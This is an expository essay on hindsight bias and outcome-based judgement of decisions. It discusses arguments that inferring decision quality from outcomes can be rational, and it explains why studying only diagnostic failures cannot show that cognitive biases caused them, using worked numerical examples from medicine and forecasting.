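In Sanchirico's experiment, Group 2 learns something from the public ball only because it doesn't know what Group 1 saw. If someone told Group 2 that the private ball was black, it would know that Group 1 had been 25 percent confident, and the public ball would add nothing. Sanchirico therefore sets two conditions for using an outcome as evidence about the decision. The decision-maker must have been in a position to know about the danger, and must now be unable or unwilling to reveal everything they knew.

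Baron and Hershey distinguish between what only the decision-maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. Only the judge knows the outcome, and it can be a clue to what only the decision-maker knew. The clue becomes less useful as the judge learns those facts directly.

The hospital example can show how quickly this happens. Suppose a second reviewer reads the doctor's notes without learning the outcome and concludes that the decision was sound. The more of the doctor's information the notes contain, the more often this reviewer will be right. The table assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to whether a decision later fails.

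| How often the blind reviewer is right | Chance the decision was unsound, before the outcome | After learning that it failed | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blind review | 20.0% | 42.9% | 22.9 |
| 70% | 9.7% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| 90% | 2.7% | 7.7% | 5.0 |
| 99% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5 |

The failure triples the odds that the decision was bad in every row, but after a favorable blind review those odds are still low. The reviewer's blindness to the outcome matters because physicians in an earlier experiment found about twice as many biases in a workup when the diagnosis seemed wrong. A reviewer who reads the notes after hearing about a death may therefore count the death twice, once directly and once through the faults it led them to find.

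Hedden's first premise applies to some hindsight experiments better than others. Sanchirico points out that the city in the drawbridge study had built the bridge and operated it for several months, so jurors could reasonably suppose that the city knew what tended to get caught underneath.

Sanchirico also doubts that Baron and Hershey fully prevented this kind of inference in their medical cases, but such an inference can't explain their roulette wheel results. The first premise can't explain Fischhoff's original finding about the British and the Gurkhas either, because readers in that study estimated what other readers of the same account would have thought.

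### What the evidence supported

Hedden's second premise is for cases like Fischhoff's, in which the reviewer has all the evidence that the decision-maker had. Hedden argues that support relations are not transparent, meaning that people can have every relevant fact and still be unsure how strongly those facts support H, and that the outcome can help them find out.

This is easiest to see in mathematics. Suppose someone has true premises that either prove H or disprove it, but the problem is too hard for them to tell which. If they then learn that H is true, they should conclude that the premises prove it.

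In a statistical example from Hedden, an analyst has data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember which of two ways to write one step of the analysis. One way gives an exposed person a 0.999 probability of getting the cancer, and the other gives 0.001. The analyst thinks the two are equally likely to be right, and so is 50 percent confident that a particular exposed person will get the cancer. If that person does get it, the analyst should become almost certain that the first way was correct. The data haven't changed, but the analyst now knows better what they supported.

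Many professional judgements involve a similar uncertainty about how to weigh evidence. A doctor might explain a patient's symptoms by one disease that fits them roughly or by two that fit them exactly, and it is hard to say how much simplicity should count. If one disease turns out to be the answer, that is slight evidence that the doctor should have given simplicity more weight. Hedden argues that this holds even for a reviewer who evaluated the evidence correctly, because they can't be sure they did. The outcome suggests that if they made an error, they probably underestimated how strongly the evidence supported a single disease.

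He also has a more general argument. Most philosophers who write about higher-order evidence, which is evidence about what one's evidence supports, think it should affect a person's opinions about the world. If a trusted specialist tells a doctor that an X-ray supports a tumour more strongly than the doctor thought, the doctor should become more confident that there is a tumour. But evidence of this kind always works in both directions:

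P(A | B) > P(A) if and only if P(B | A) > P(B)

If learning A should raise confidence in B, then learning B should raise confidence in A, because each is true exactly when A and B occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated. So if learning that the X-ray strongly supports a tumour should raise confidence in a tumour, finding the tumour should raise confidence that the X-ray strongly supported it. Hedden and Dorst (2021) extend this idea in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, arguing that, on standard assumptions, almost all evidence is partly evidence about what it is rational to think.

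### Would an ideal reasoner already know?

Hedden considers a serious objection to the second premise. Facts about what evidence supports seem knowable by reasoning alone, like the facts of mathematics. An ideally rational person would therefore already know them and would learn nothing from the outcome about what the evidence supported. Hindsight bias of this kind would then still depart from ideal rationality.

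He first replies that the objection would make hindsight bias much less embarrassing, because everyone already knows that people fall short of an ideal that includes knowing every truth of logic. Since people fall short of it, they are still right to revise their view of the evidence after learning the outcome.

Hedden also doubts that ideal reasoners would have this knowledge. Perfect logic may not be enough to work out how to weigh simplicity against fit, just as it may not be enough to work out fundamental facts about ethics. Ideal reasoners may not even be certain about logic. Hedden borrows a case from the philosopher David Christensen, in which an ideal reasoner correctly proves a theorem and then hears that someone put a drug in her coffee. The drug causes 99 percent of people to make subtle errors of logic without noticing. She made no mistake, but it would be unreasonable for her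 to be certain of that, so it seems unreasonable for her to be certain of the theorem.

Hedden doesn't claim that these replies settle the matter. The answer makes little difference to people who review decisions, because no hospital reviewer or juror is an ideal reasoner. The objection also doesn't affect the first premise, since even an ideal reasoner can be unsure what someone else knew.

A bigger difficulty with using the argument in a review is that evidence can strongly support a conclusion without anyone being to blame for missing it. In the mathematical example, the premises proved H all along, but nobody would criticize a person for failing to solve a Fields Medal problem in an afternoon. Similarly, a death may show that a doctor's findings supported a diagnosis more strongly than anyone realized, without showing that a competent doctor could have seen this in the time available.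 Hedden's partial answer, in a footnote, is that people's confidence usually follows their evidence at least roughly, so stronger support also makes it more likely that the decision-maker, or an average person, would have expected the event. But confidence follows evidence less closely on hard problems, where the second premise matters most.

### How much hindsight is reasonable?

Hedden doesn't claim that hindsight bias is always rational. People may change their view of the earlier evidence more than the outcome justifies, or for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as a need for closure or a wish to protect their self-esteem.

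A simple model shows how far a reviewer should go. Suppose a reviewer thinks a doctor's evidence made a heart attack either 20 percent or 40 percent likely, and finds the two figures equally plausible. The average is 30 percent. If the patient has a heart attack, the higher figure becomes twice as probable as the lower one, because heart attacks happen twice as often when their probability is 40 percent. The new average is 2/3 × 40 + 1/3 × 20, or about 33 percent. In general, if S is the degree of support and the reviewer treats S as the chance that the event will happen:

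increase in the average estimate of S = variance of S / average of S

The variance measures how unsure the reviewer is about S. A reviewer who is very unsure may reasonably change their estimate a lot, as in Hedden's cancer example, and one who is certain should not change it at all.

In the Dutch survey's abdominal pain case, the average estimated risk was 14.9 percent among those told no outcome and 32.4 percent among those told of a bad one. A change that large would be reasonable for a doctor who thought the risk was probably about 7 percent but saw a one-in-five chance that it was about 47 percent. That seems like a lot of doubt, even allowing for facts that the written case left out. This check is rough because it applies a model of one person to the averages of different groups, but it suggests that the two premises may justify only part of the effect.

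Hedden suggests that trying to remove hindsight bias by hiding outcomes from jurors, or by asking them to imagine why the opposite might have happened, may be counterproductive if hindsight often makes them more accurate. Sanchirico argues more cautiously that a correction will go too far if it is based on an experiment that counts a reasonable inference as part of the bias. And if jurors infer too little from outcomes, an irrational hindsight bias might compensate, so removing it would do harm. But Sanchirico accepts that the bias exists and may still lead jurors to find people negligent for accidents they could not have predicted.

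### Remembering one's own opinion

Sanchirico limits this defence to judgements about other people. He thinks people are irrational when they use an outcome to estimate what they themselves used to think. Kevin Dorst, Hedden's co-author, disputes this in *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, a 2024 post about pundits who said they had long worried that Joe Biden was too old to campaign effectively.

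Dorst starts with an estimate of someone else's opinion. Readers don't know whether he likes broccoli, or how likely his brother thinks it is that he does. They might guess that his brother would say 60 percent. If Dorst then tells them that he does like broccoli, they should raise the guess to perhaps 80 or 90 percent, because his brother probably knows. Dorst argues that people should treat their own earlier opinions in the same way, provided two conditions hold:

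- *Prior uncertainty*: they are not certain exactly how confident they were.
- *Prior trust*: they think that their confidence, whatever it was, tended to be higher for things that were true.

Let X be the probability a person really gave to an event, and let e be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Dorst proves that the person's estimate of X should rise when they learn of the event if and only if X and e have positive covariance, which means that they tend to be high together:

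E(X | e) > E(X) if and only if Cov(X, e) > 0

Here E(X) is the person's average estimate of X, and E(X | e) is their average estimate after learning that the event happened. Someone who says "75 percent" about an election can't be sure that this number exactly matches their opinion. If they also trust their judgement, it follows mathematically that they must show hindsight bias.

Dorst argues that people should revise their estimate of what they thought before the outcome occurred. This is more surprising than the ordinary idea of learning from experience. Roese and Vohs note that experienced decision-makers often confuse the two, reasoning that "only fools wouldn't know more after learning an outcome than before it occurred".

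Commenters on the post objected that a person who gave a number already knows what they thought. One compared the argument to an exam, where seeing the right answers afterwards doesn't entitle anyone to claim they "really" knew them. Another warned that forecasters who remember their predictions this way will systematically overrate their own accuracy. Dorst replied that the number was only an estimate of an underlying opinion, so a later estimate can be higher without being worse.

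Dorst has a good argument about opinions that nobody wrote down, if people have underlying opinions that they can only estimate. But many memory experiments ask people what number they gave, which has a correct answer, and people who on average remember a higher number than they gave are making an error. A forecaster who wants to know how good their judgement was should check the written record.

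Dorst himself names two other limits. People with clear evidence of the objective probabilities shouldn't show hindsight bias, because they know what their earlier opinion was. He cites an experiment in which such evidence reduced or eliminated the bias. The theorem also doesn't show that people change their estimates by the right amount, since they may trust their earlier judgement too much.

### Rewarding results when nobody can see the reasoning

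An employer may have good reason to reward results even if it doesn't want to infer anything about a particular decision. Suppose careful work leads to sound decisions and careless work to unsound ones, with the failure rates from the hospital example. The employer can't see who is being careful, so it pays a bonus for each success. Careful workers receive the bonus 90 percent of the time and careless ones 70 percent, so being careful raises a worker's expected pay by 20 percent of the bonus. If a worker considers the extra effort equivalent to losing $100, any bonus above $500 makes being careful worthwhile.

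One careful worker in ten will still miss the bonus through bad luck. The employer can admit this, because the scheme works by changing what people do beforehand and does not require anyone to call a failed decision careless. If the employer could watch the work, it could pay $100 for care whatever the outcome.

Baron and Hershey give related reasons for punishing people more severely when the consequences are worse. It is usually hard to establish what someone knew, and serious harm is a clue to how negligent they were. Punishing by results may also set clearer precedents for others. Results are especially useful when decision-makers have a reason to deceive the people judging them. Baron and Hershey consider judging by outcomes relatively harmless in everyday life, but they want more care in malpractice suits and elections, where judging a decision to be bad has serious consequences.

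An incentive can also push people towards the wrong goal. An intelligence agency that punishes missed attacks but ignores false alarms encourages its analysts to warn too often. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, argues that outcomes are a defensible direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions. For example, the decision-maker may need the right incentives and enough information to learn the objective probabilities.

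Results are more informative when there are many of them. Suppose 80 percent of doctors have a 10 percent chance of failing in any case, and the rest have a 30 percent chance. If a doctor fails in a single case, the chance that he or she is in the worse group is 43 percent. With six failures in 20 similar cases, the chance is 84 percent, and with two it is only 2 percent. It is therefore much safer to judge a person by a long record that includes the successes than to judge one decision by its result.

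### An experiment with forecasters

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested whether outcome accountability, or having to answer for results, improves people's judgement. Earlier experiments had mostly favoured process accountability, or having to answer for how one decided. Outcome accountability seemed to make people stick with losing projects and think less carefully. But those experiments usually lasted a single session, and chance usually played only a small role.

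Chang and colleagues used a ten-month forecasting tournament with up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. They gave participants 90 minutes of forecasting training, then randomly assigned more than a thousand of them to different kinds of accountability. The outcome group was accountable for accuracy and could use any method. The process group was accountable for following good practice, and the researchers promised that bad luck would not lower their scores. A hybrid group was accountable for both equally.

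Half of the process score was based on behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and reading news stories. For the other half, trained forecasters rated the written reasons for each forecast without seeing the forecast itself.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened, and runs from 0 (best) to 2. A forecaster who gives one of two options a 75 percent chance scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 if it happens and 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125 if it doesn't. A forecaster can be unlucky on a single question, but over many questions forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

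The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages:

| Group | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Outcome accountability | 0.28 |
| Hybrid | 0.30 |
| Process accountability | 0.33 |
| No accountability | 0.41 |

On a question with two options, always giving the correct one a 63 percent chance would score about 0.28, and always giving it 59 percent would score about 0.33. Outcome accountability therefore had a real but modest advantage over process accountability. The advantage was even smaller for individual forecasters, and it disappeared on one of the two accuracy measures. Individuals in the two groups did about equally well on early questions, and the outcome group took the lead on later ones, which fits the idea that people learned from their results.

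The comparison with the group that had no accountability is weaker, because Chang and colleagues recruited that group separately and did not train it, so its members may have differed in other ways. Training probably doesn't explain the gap, because trained and untrained forecasters who were accountable for outcomes scored almost the same in another comparison, at 0.28 and 0.27.

The groups also received different feedback. The outcome group got accuracy scores whenever a question closed, about three times a month. The process group learned what had happened but didn't receive a detailed breakdown of its accuracy until the season ended. Some of the outcome group's advantage may therefore have come from better information about its mistakes rather than from having to answer for them. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that more detailed feedback might have helped the process group, and that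 different guidelines might have worked better.

The experiment's forecasters also had unusually good conditions for learning from results, because they faced more than a hundred clear questions and regularly learned the answers. A hospital reviewing one unexpected death doesn't have these conditions. The experiment supports holding people to account for a long series of results, which is different from inferring a bias from a single failure.

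Process accountability did have one advantage, which was that it produced more persuasive explanations. Other forecasters changed their own forecasts 10.6 percent of the time after reading the process group's written reasons, compared with 9.9 percent for the hybrid group's and 8.2 percent for the outcome group's. About 85 percent of these changes improved accuracy, whichever group had written the reasons.

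## Why studying failures alone cannot show that a bias caused them

Hospitals, courts and researchers mostly review decisions that ended badly, because people report or complain about them. A reviewer who reads a hundred missed diagnoses and finds the same shortcut in most of them will suspect that the shortcut caused the errors. Drawing conclusions from cases chosen because they went wrong, without comparable cases that went right, is called selection on failure.

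Suppose the doctors in a clinic diagnose 10,000 patients, using a shortcut for 9,000 and a full workup for the other 1,000.

| | Failed | Succeeded | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 | 5% |
| Full workup | 80 | 920 | 1,000 | 8% |
| All patients | 530 | 9,470 | 10,000 | 5.3% |

The doctors used the shortcut in 450 of the 530 failures, or 85 percent. But they used it for 90 percent of all patients, and it failed less often than the full workup. A reviewer who sees only the failures can't discover this, because the same 530 failures could also come from a clinic that used the shortcut for half of its 10,000 patients. There the shortcut would fail 9 percent of the time and the workup 1.6 percent.

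The general relationship is:

(shortcut's share of failures) / (shortcut's share of all cases) = (shortcut's failure rate) / (overall failure rate)

In the first clinic, both sides equal 0.94. Someone who studies only failures learns just the first of these four numbers.

*Avoiding Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making* justifies teaching physicians about biases because biases are "overrepresented in cases of diagnostic failure". The formula shows that a shortcut overrepresented among failures fails more often than average, which is a good reason to be wary of it. But nobody can show that a shortcut is overrepresented without also counting its use in successful cases. The article makes that count impossible by defining bias by its outcome. Under this definition, no successful case can contain a bias, so biases will be overrepresented among failures however well the heuristics work.

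### Harder cases

Even the full table doesn't show that the shortcut is safer. Doctors may order a full workup when a case looks difficult, and difficult cases fail more often whatever the doctor does. *Cognitive Heuristic Use During Diagnostic Reasoning* (Payne, 2011) tracked the heuristics people used as they diagnosed cases and found that case difficulty was an important factor in their errors.

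The clinic's totals could hide the following pattern:

| | Shortcut: failures | Full workup: failures |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 340 of 8,500 (4%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Hard cases | 110 of 500 (22%) | 76 of 800 (9.5%) |
| All cases | 450 of 9,000 (5%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |

The full workup is now about twice as safe as the shortcut for both easy and hard cases. It looks worse overall only because the doctors used it mostly for hard cases. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. With different numbers, the shortcut could still be safer in both rows, so a fair comparison has to include successes as well as failures and compare cases of similar difficulty.

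### How researchers collected diagnostic errors

Much of the evidence that biases cause diagnostic errors comes from collections of errors. In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) studied 100 cases of error. They found the cases through autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospital quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths.

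Graber and colleagues found only "no fault" causes in seven cases. They used medical records and, where possible, interviews with the doctors to identify 548 contributing factors in the other 93. Cognitive factors contributed to 74 percent of the errors, and system problems, such as poor communication, contributed to 65 percent. The most common single cause was premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis too early. They rarely found that the doctor lacked knowledge.

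These figures may help a hospital decide where to look for improvements. They can't show that premature closure made an error more likely, because the study had no correct diagnoses for comparison. Doctors also stop considering alternatives when their first diagnosis is right, which is usually appropriate.

It is also hard to tell whether an incomplete search led to the wrong diagnosis or resulted from it. A doctor who has the wrong disease in mind usually won't order the test for the right one. To a reviewer, the missing test looks like a search that ended too soon, but the doctor may never have thought of the right disease.

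Croskerry and Campbell (2021), in *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*, examined 30 emergency cases in depth. The cases came from a database of significant diagnostic failures that had reached the clinical chiefs of two emergency departments for review. They left out minor missed injuries and included a case only if the physician was willing to help reconstruct the reasoning. The clinical chiefs who evaluated the cases regularly taught about how doctors think.

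In the 30 cases, Croskerry and Campbell identified biases 168 times, or between five and six times per case. They found definite gaps in knowledge in only five cases. They concluded that doctors fail to apply what they know, because of biases, far more often than they lack knowledge.

This comparison holds gaps in knowledge to a stricter standard of proof than biases. Croskerry and Campbell counted a gap in knowledge when it was definite, which usually meant that the doctor admitted to it. They counted a bias when it was "probable", and they accept that there is "no tangible proof" of any of the 168. Counting probable gaps in knowledge as well would have narrowed the difference by an unknown amount.

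The categories also overlap. A doctor who stayed with a wrong first impression can fit the descriptions of anchoring, confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), premature closure and diagnosis momentum (an early label that becomes harder to question as staff pass it on). One mistake can therefore add four biases to the total.

Croskerry and Campbell give a good reason for studying real cases. Written cases in experiments leave out the fatigue, interruptions and confusion of an emergency department, which the physicians in their study could describe. Croskerry and Campbell also respond to the charge of hindsight bias. They argue that hindsight itself is just learning from experience, and that knowledgeable reviewers who assess the information objectively may be able to keep the bias small.

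That reply is optimistic, given that physicians interested in diagnostic error found about twice as many biases in a workup when the diagnosis seemed wrong. But selection would be a problem even for reviewers with no hindsight bias. The two departments together handle 115,000 visits a year, and studying 30 failures can't show how often the same thinking led to the right diagnosis in the other visits.

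Memory can select cases even more strongly than a referral system. In *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, Watari, Tokuda and colleagues (2022) asked 130 physicians, just before workshops on clinical reasoning, to each describe the diagnostic error they remembered most vividly. About 80 percent of those who answered a question about frequency said they encountered diagnostic errors at least several times a month, so many were choosing one case from what may have been hundreds. The median physician was 18 years past graduation, but the median error dated from the fourth year after graduation. Watari and colleagues acknowledge that physicians were more likely to recall painful errors.

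The physicians then read short explanations of ten biases and marked the ones they thought had affected their case. They marked 3.08 on average. Sixty percent chose anchoring, 58.5 percent premature closure and 46.2 percent availability. The survey described premature closure as "a strong bias that may contribute most to errors", which may have encouraged physicians to choose it.

Watari and colleagues also asked the physicians to divide ten points among the causes of the error. Cognitive bias received the most, an average of 3.37. But the only other options were the situation and how the doctor had gathered data, so a physician who had simply not known enough had no obvious place to put the points.

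Surgical research has similar problems. *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings* (Aylmore, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 studies and concluded that biases contribute to surgical errors. It cites one project that covered 5,256 operations and attributed 38 of 182 adverse events to cognitive biases. Interpreting the 38 would require knowing how often surgeons thought the same way during the roughly 5,000 operations without an adverse event.

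Another study in the review examined which biases were associated with severe harm in 655 general surgery cases with complications. It compared severe with minor harm, but every patient had a complication. A habit could be more common among the severe complications and still prevent complications overall. Aylmore and colleagues describe the evidence as low quality, mainly because many studies relied on simulated cases and unvalidated surveys.

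Studies of malpractice claims have a further selection problem. *Framing diagnostic error* (Hunter, Singareddy and Mundt, 2024) points out that patients are more likely to sue after serious harm, and that some lack the money or knowledge to sue at all. A set of claims therefore overrepresents errors that seriously harmed people who were able to sue.

### Bias or lack of knowledge

The strongest rival explanation for many of these errors is that the doctor didn't know enough. McLaughlin, Eva and Norman (2014) argue in *Reexamining our bias against heuristics* that people often blame heuristics for diagnostic errors with another cause. They see knowledge as the root cause of both good and bad diagnoses, and the heuristic as a step between the knowledge and the diagnosis.

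An experienced dermatologist and a student might both name the first disease that a rash brings to mind. If only the dermatologist is right, the shortcut can't explain the difference, because both of them used it. The difference is that the dermatologist remembers more rashes. A reviewer who saw only the student's error could call it availability bias and recommend slower thinking, when the student needed to see more patients. Reviewers would call the same shortcut a heuristic if it had led to a correct diagnosis, and nobody knows how many such shortcuts they would find if they searched correct diagnoses too.

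Croskerry and Campbell reply that not knowing about a disease is very different from knowing it in detail and failing to consider it. They are right that the two call for different remedies, but one of their own cases shows how hard it is to tell them apart. An emergency physician mistook an imperforate hymen, a membrane that blocks the vagina, for the head of a baby about to be born. He had heard of the condition but had never seen a case or even a photograph of one.

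Croskerry and Campbell counted this as a gap in knowledge, which seems correct. But if knowledge includes having seen enough examples to recognize a disease, other doctors in the study may have had gaps too. A doctor could know every textbook fact about a rare disease and still fail to think of it because they had never seen it in a patient. So part of the dispute is about what counts as knowledge, and finding more failures won't settle that question.

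*Relating Faults in Diagnostic Reasoning With Diagnostic Errors and Patient Harm* (Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues, 2012) used a better sample. Four experts reviewed the records of 247 patients with shortness of breath at five Dutch hospitals, looking for faults in the doctors' reasoning whether or not the diagnosis was wrong. They traced the faults largely to what safety researchers call mistakes, which are errors in knowledge or interpretation. This gives some support to McLaughlin and colleagues, although others might call an error of interpretation a bias.

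Another result from the Japanese survey hints that knowledge matters. Physicians were much less likely to say that bias had contributed to an error if they made it in the first two years after graduation. Watari and colleagues suggest that doctors at that stage more often lack experience and basic knowledge. This is plausible, but the same pattern can appear in a collection of failures even when bias and lack of knowledge are unrelated.

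Suppose that in 10,000 cases, doctors lack the necessary knowledge in 1,000 and anchor on a wrong impression in 1,000. The two problems are unrelated, so they occur together in 100 cases. Either one causes a failure, and nothing else does. The results are:

| | Failures | Failures with anchoring | Share with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor lacked the knowledge | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Doctor had the knowledge | 900 | 900 | 100% |

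Doctors anchored in 10 percent of all cases, whether or not they had the knowledge. But someone who studied only these 1,900 failures might conclude that knowledgeable doctors are ten times as prone to anchoring. Each failure came from missing knowledge, anchoring or both, so the doctors who failed despite having the knowledge must have anchored. Real failures have more than two possible causes, which makes the distortion smaller but doesn't remove it.

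### When reviewers' labels become data

Researchers must decide which cases were errors before they can count the biases in them. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* describes a 48-year-old woman who came to an emergency room with abdominal pain. The physician considered a bowel obstruction but talked with her about first trying a constipation medicine, to avoid the radiation and cost of a CT scan. She was to return if it didn't work. She came back the next day, and a scan showed an obstruction that needed surgery.

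Experts at a 2013 research meeting debated whether this was a diagnostic error. Most thought it was an error if her symptoms had made an obstructed hernia likely on the first day. If constipation had been much more likely, waiting might have been good practice. This test is sensible, but probably no one would have applied it if the medicine had worked. Most people would have approved of the physician's decision, and the case would never have entered a collection of errors.

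A case can also be classified as an error because reviewers recorded a bias. In *Evaluation of a Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Diagnostic Errors*, Tabaie, Tran and colleagues (2024) used case reviews from ten American hospitals to train software that finds possible errors. They counted a patient as having experienced a diagnostic error if reviewers had recorded any of seven indicators, including a delayed or missed diagnosis and "confirmation or fixation bias".

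The following example shows what this could do to a study of bias. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 patients, and doctors got the diagnosis wrong for 50. Reviewers see signs of fixation in 20 percent of the wrong diagnoses and 20 percent of the right ones, so fixation has no connection with being wrong. The definition of an error then determines what the data show:

| What counts as an error | Number of errors | Errors involving fixation | Non-errors involving fixation |
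|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong diagnosis | 50 | 10 (20%) | 190 of 950 (20%) |
| A wrong diagnosis or fixation | 240 | 200 (83%) | 0 of 760 (0%) |

Under the second definition, fixation appears to be involved in most errors and never to occur without an error. How much this distorts a hospital's actual data depends on how many patients are counted as errors only because of the bias label.

Tabaie and colleagues wanted to reduce the work of finding cases to review, not to explain why errors happen, and a broad definition is reasonable for that purpose. Of 1,704 patients, 126 met the definition. Reviewers had recorded an error for 24 percent of the patients that the study's best model flagged, compared with about 7 percent of all patients.

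But the software learned from reviewers' decisions and the words in patients' notes. If a hospital used it to choose cases for review, past judgements about bias would influence which doctors came under suspicion next. Researchers who later used those reviews to measure how often bias causes errors would partly be measuring the reviewers' habits.

The data don't suggest that reviewers recorded an error just because a patient died. They recorded one for 54 of the 915 patients who died (6 percent) and 72 of the 789 who survived (9 percent). However, this isn't a clean test of outcome bias, because the two groups may have differed in many other ways.

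### Experiments that create a bias

Experiments provide better evidence for bias explanations than collections of failures do, because an experimenter can create the conditions for a bias and see whether doctors make more errors. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy among internal medicine residents* (Mamede et al., 2010), medical residents first worked on a set of cases and then diagnosed new ones, some of which resembled the earlier cases but had different diagnoses. Second-year residents did worse on these lookalikes than on the other new cases.

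The researchers chose which cases would resemble earlier ones, so this result doesn't come from selecting failures. A general lack of knowledge also explains it poorly. As Crowley and colleagues note, the second-year residents showed significantly more availability bias than the first-years, who presumably knew less. Perhaps a doctor needs some experience before a recent case comes to mind readily.

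Other researchers have produced similar effects. Hunter and colleagues describe a randomized trial of 46 resident physicians in which those given information about dengue fever beforehand were more likely to misdiagnose. Aylmore and colleagues describe an experiment that gave orthopaedic surgeons cases with an incorrect diagnosis from the referring doctor. The researchers found confirmation bias in 26.3 percent of the surgeons' first diagnoses and 19.5 percent of their final ones.

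These experiments show that a misleading recent case or a wrong referral can cause errors, but not how many hospital errors happen this way, because the experimenters designed the cases so that relying on either would mislead doctors. In two dermatology experiments, seeing an earlier example of the same disease helped doctors reach the right diagnosis. Thinking of a recent case can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the next patient has the same disease.

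Suppose a recent case raises a doctor's accuracy by 10 percentage points when the next similar-looking patient has the same disease, and lowers it by 20 points when the patient has a different one. If p is the probability of the same disease, the average effect is:

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

The habit helps on average when p is above two-thirds. An experiment that uses only lookalikes sets p at zero, so it measures the harm accurately but leaves out the benefit. To tell which effect is larger in practice, researchers would need to know how often real patients resemble recent ones and have the same disease.

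Experimenters can't always produce the bias. Aylmore and colleagues report that when researchers gave 73 surgeons written cases with details meant to trigger anchoring, availability or confirmation bias, the details made no significant difference to their decisions. The written cases may have been too artificial. Croskerry and Campbell make this objection to such research, citing a review of 213 studies of biases and heuristics in medicine, 77 percent of which used hypothetical cases. The experiments have the comparisons that collections of failures lack, but they provide little evidence of how often the same biases cause errors in a real emergency department.

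### Looking for bias in ordinary cases

The simplest way to compare real decisions fairly is to have reviewers judge the doctors' notes without knowing the outcome. The hospital should mix failures with successes, because a reviewer who knows that every case ended badly isn't blind to the outcome. Reviewers would still have only the notes, which often leave out what the doctor considered and rejected.

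A hospital needn't review every success. In the imaginary clinic, researchers could take all 530 failures and a random 530 of the 9,470 successes. They should find the shortcut in 450 of the failures and in about 479 of the successes. Epidemiologists compare such groups with an odds ratio:

(450 / 80) / (479 / 51) ≈ 0.6

A ratio below 1 means the shortcut is less common among failures than among successes. The full table led to the same conclusion, but this comparison uses about a tenth of the files.

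Researchers can then account for difficulty by matching cases on it. If the clinic's cases followed the earlier pattern of easy and hard patients, comparing hard failures only with hard successes would give a ratio of about 2.7, and the same comparison for easy cases would give about 2.0. The shortcut would now correctly look worse than the workup. Researchers would have to judge difficulty from what the doctor could see at the time, because any case looks harder once people know that someone got it wrong.

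A random sample doesn't help identify what causes errors if researchers then look for causes only among the errors. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, a study of Swiss hospitals, used randomly ordered admissions and found errors in 52 of 347 patients, or about 15 percent, which is a useful estimate of how common errors are. The most common contributing factor, present in 40 of the 52, was a failure to consider the correct diagnosis. But a doctor who made the correct diagnosis must have considered it, so this factor could hardly have appeared in cases without errors, and it describes the errors without explaining them.

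Researchers can also record the reasoning while it happens. Crowley and colleagues did this with their pathology software, and their figures for diagnoses entered straight after a single finding allow a real version of the two-by-two table. Each of the 71 pathologists completed about 31 cases, with the following averages:

| Average cases per pathologist | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
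| Went straight from a finding to a diagnosis | 1.1 | 0.5 | 69% |
| All other cases | 9.1 | 20.7 | 31% |

Pathologists were right more than twice as often when they took this shortcut as in other cases. A reviewer with only the wrong diagnoses would have seen the 0.5 and called it representativeness bias.

The table doesn't prove that jumping to a diagnosis makes pathologists more accurate, because they probably did it when a slide looked easy. Many of them may also not have known these rare diseases well enough, whatever shortcuts they used. Crowley and colleagues gave the pathologists study material before each set of cases so that the software wouldn't count errors from ignorance as bias, but the pathologists still got about two-thirds of the diagnoses wrong.

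Abdulmohdi (2026), in *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making*, recorded reasoning in a more realistic setting. Twenty-three nursing students each spent 15 minutes caring for a manikin that simulated a patient getting worse after surgery. They said what they were thinking as they worked and later discussed a video of their performance. Abdulmohdi coded 166 instances of bias from their words and actions, using definitions written beforehand and ignoring whether each decision was right.

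This method defines a bias without reference to failure, and for some biases it also supplies a clear standard. Nurses learn to check a patient's airway first, then breathing, then circulation, and Abdulmohdi coded an "order effect" when students departed from that sequence. One student heard the patient report being short of breath and began by taking her temperature. An observer can recognize that departure without knowing how the patient fared.

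Other codes are less convincing. One student suspected that a patient fresh from surgery was losing blood. Abdulmohdi coded this as availability, but accepted that the suspicion was a sensible first idea. He notes that some of the 166 instances may have been reasonable shortcuts.

He nevertheless concludes that biases clearly influenced the outcomes of the students' decisions, which his evidence doesn't establish. Eight students failed to recognize the problem or the key treatment, and 15 delayed treatment. If those groups don't overlap, they account for all 23 students, which leaves no successful group for comparison. Even a study that records reasoning as it happens needs that comparison to show that a bias caused the failures.

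The same approach is possible with real patients. *Identification of factors associated with diagnostic error in primary care* sets out a plan to study 384 episodes of breathlessness in Granada, Spain. Family doctors write down their first impression and the three most likely diagnoses after examining the patient, then fill in a second questionnaire after confirming the diagnosis. Hindsight can't alter the first answers, and the study includes every episode, whether or not the doctor is right.

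Airlines can observe ordinary work directly through a Line Operations Safety Audit, in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on routine flights and record problems, the crew's errors and how the crew deals with them. Crews make many errors that they catch or that have no consequences, so an airline can learn how often an error occurs without harm. An investigator who finds that a crew made the same error before a crash can then check whether it was unusual. However, pilots may behave more carefully when someone is watching, and an observer can see what a pilot does more easily than why.

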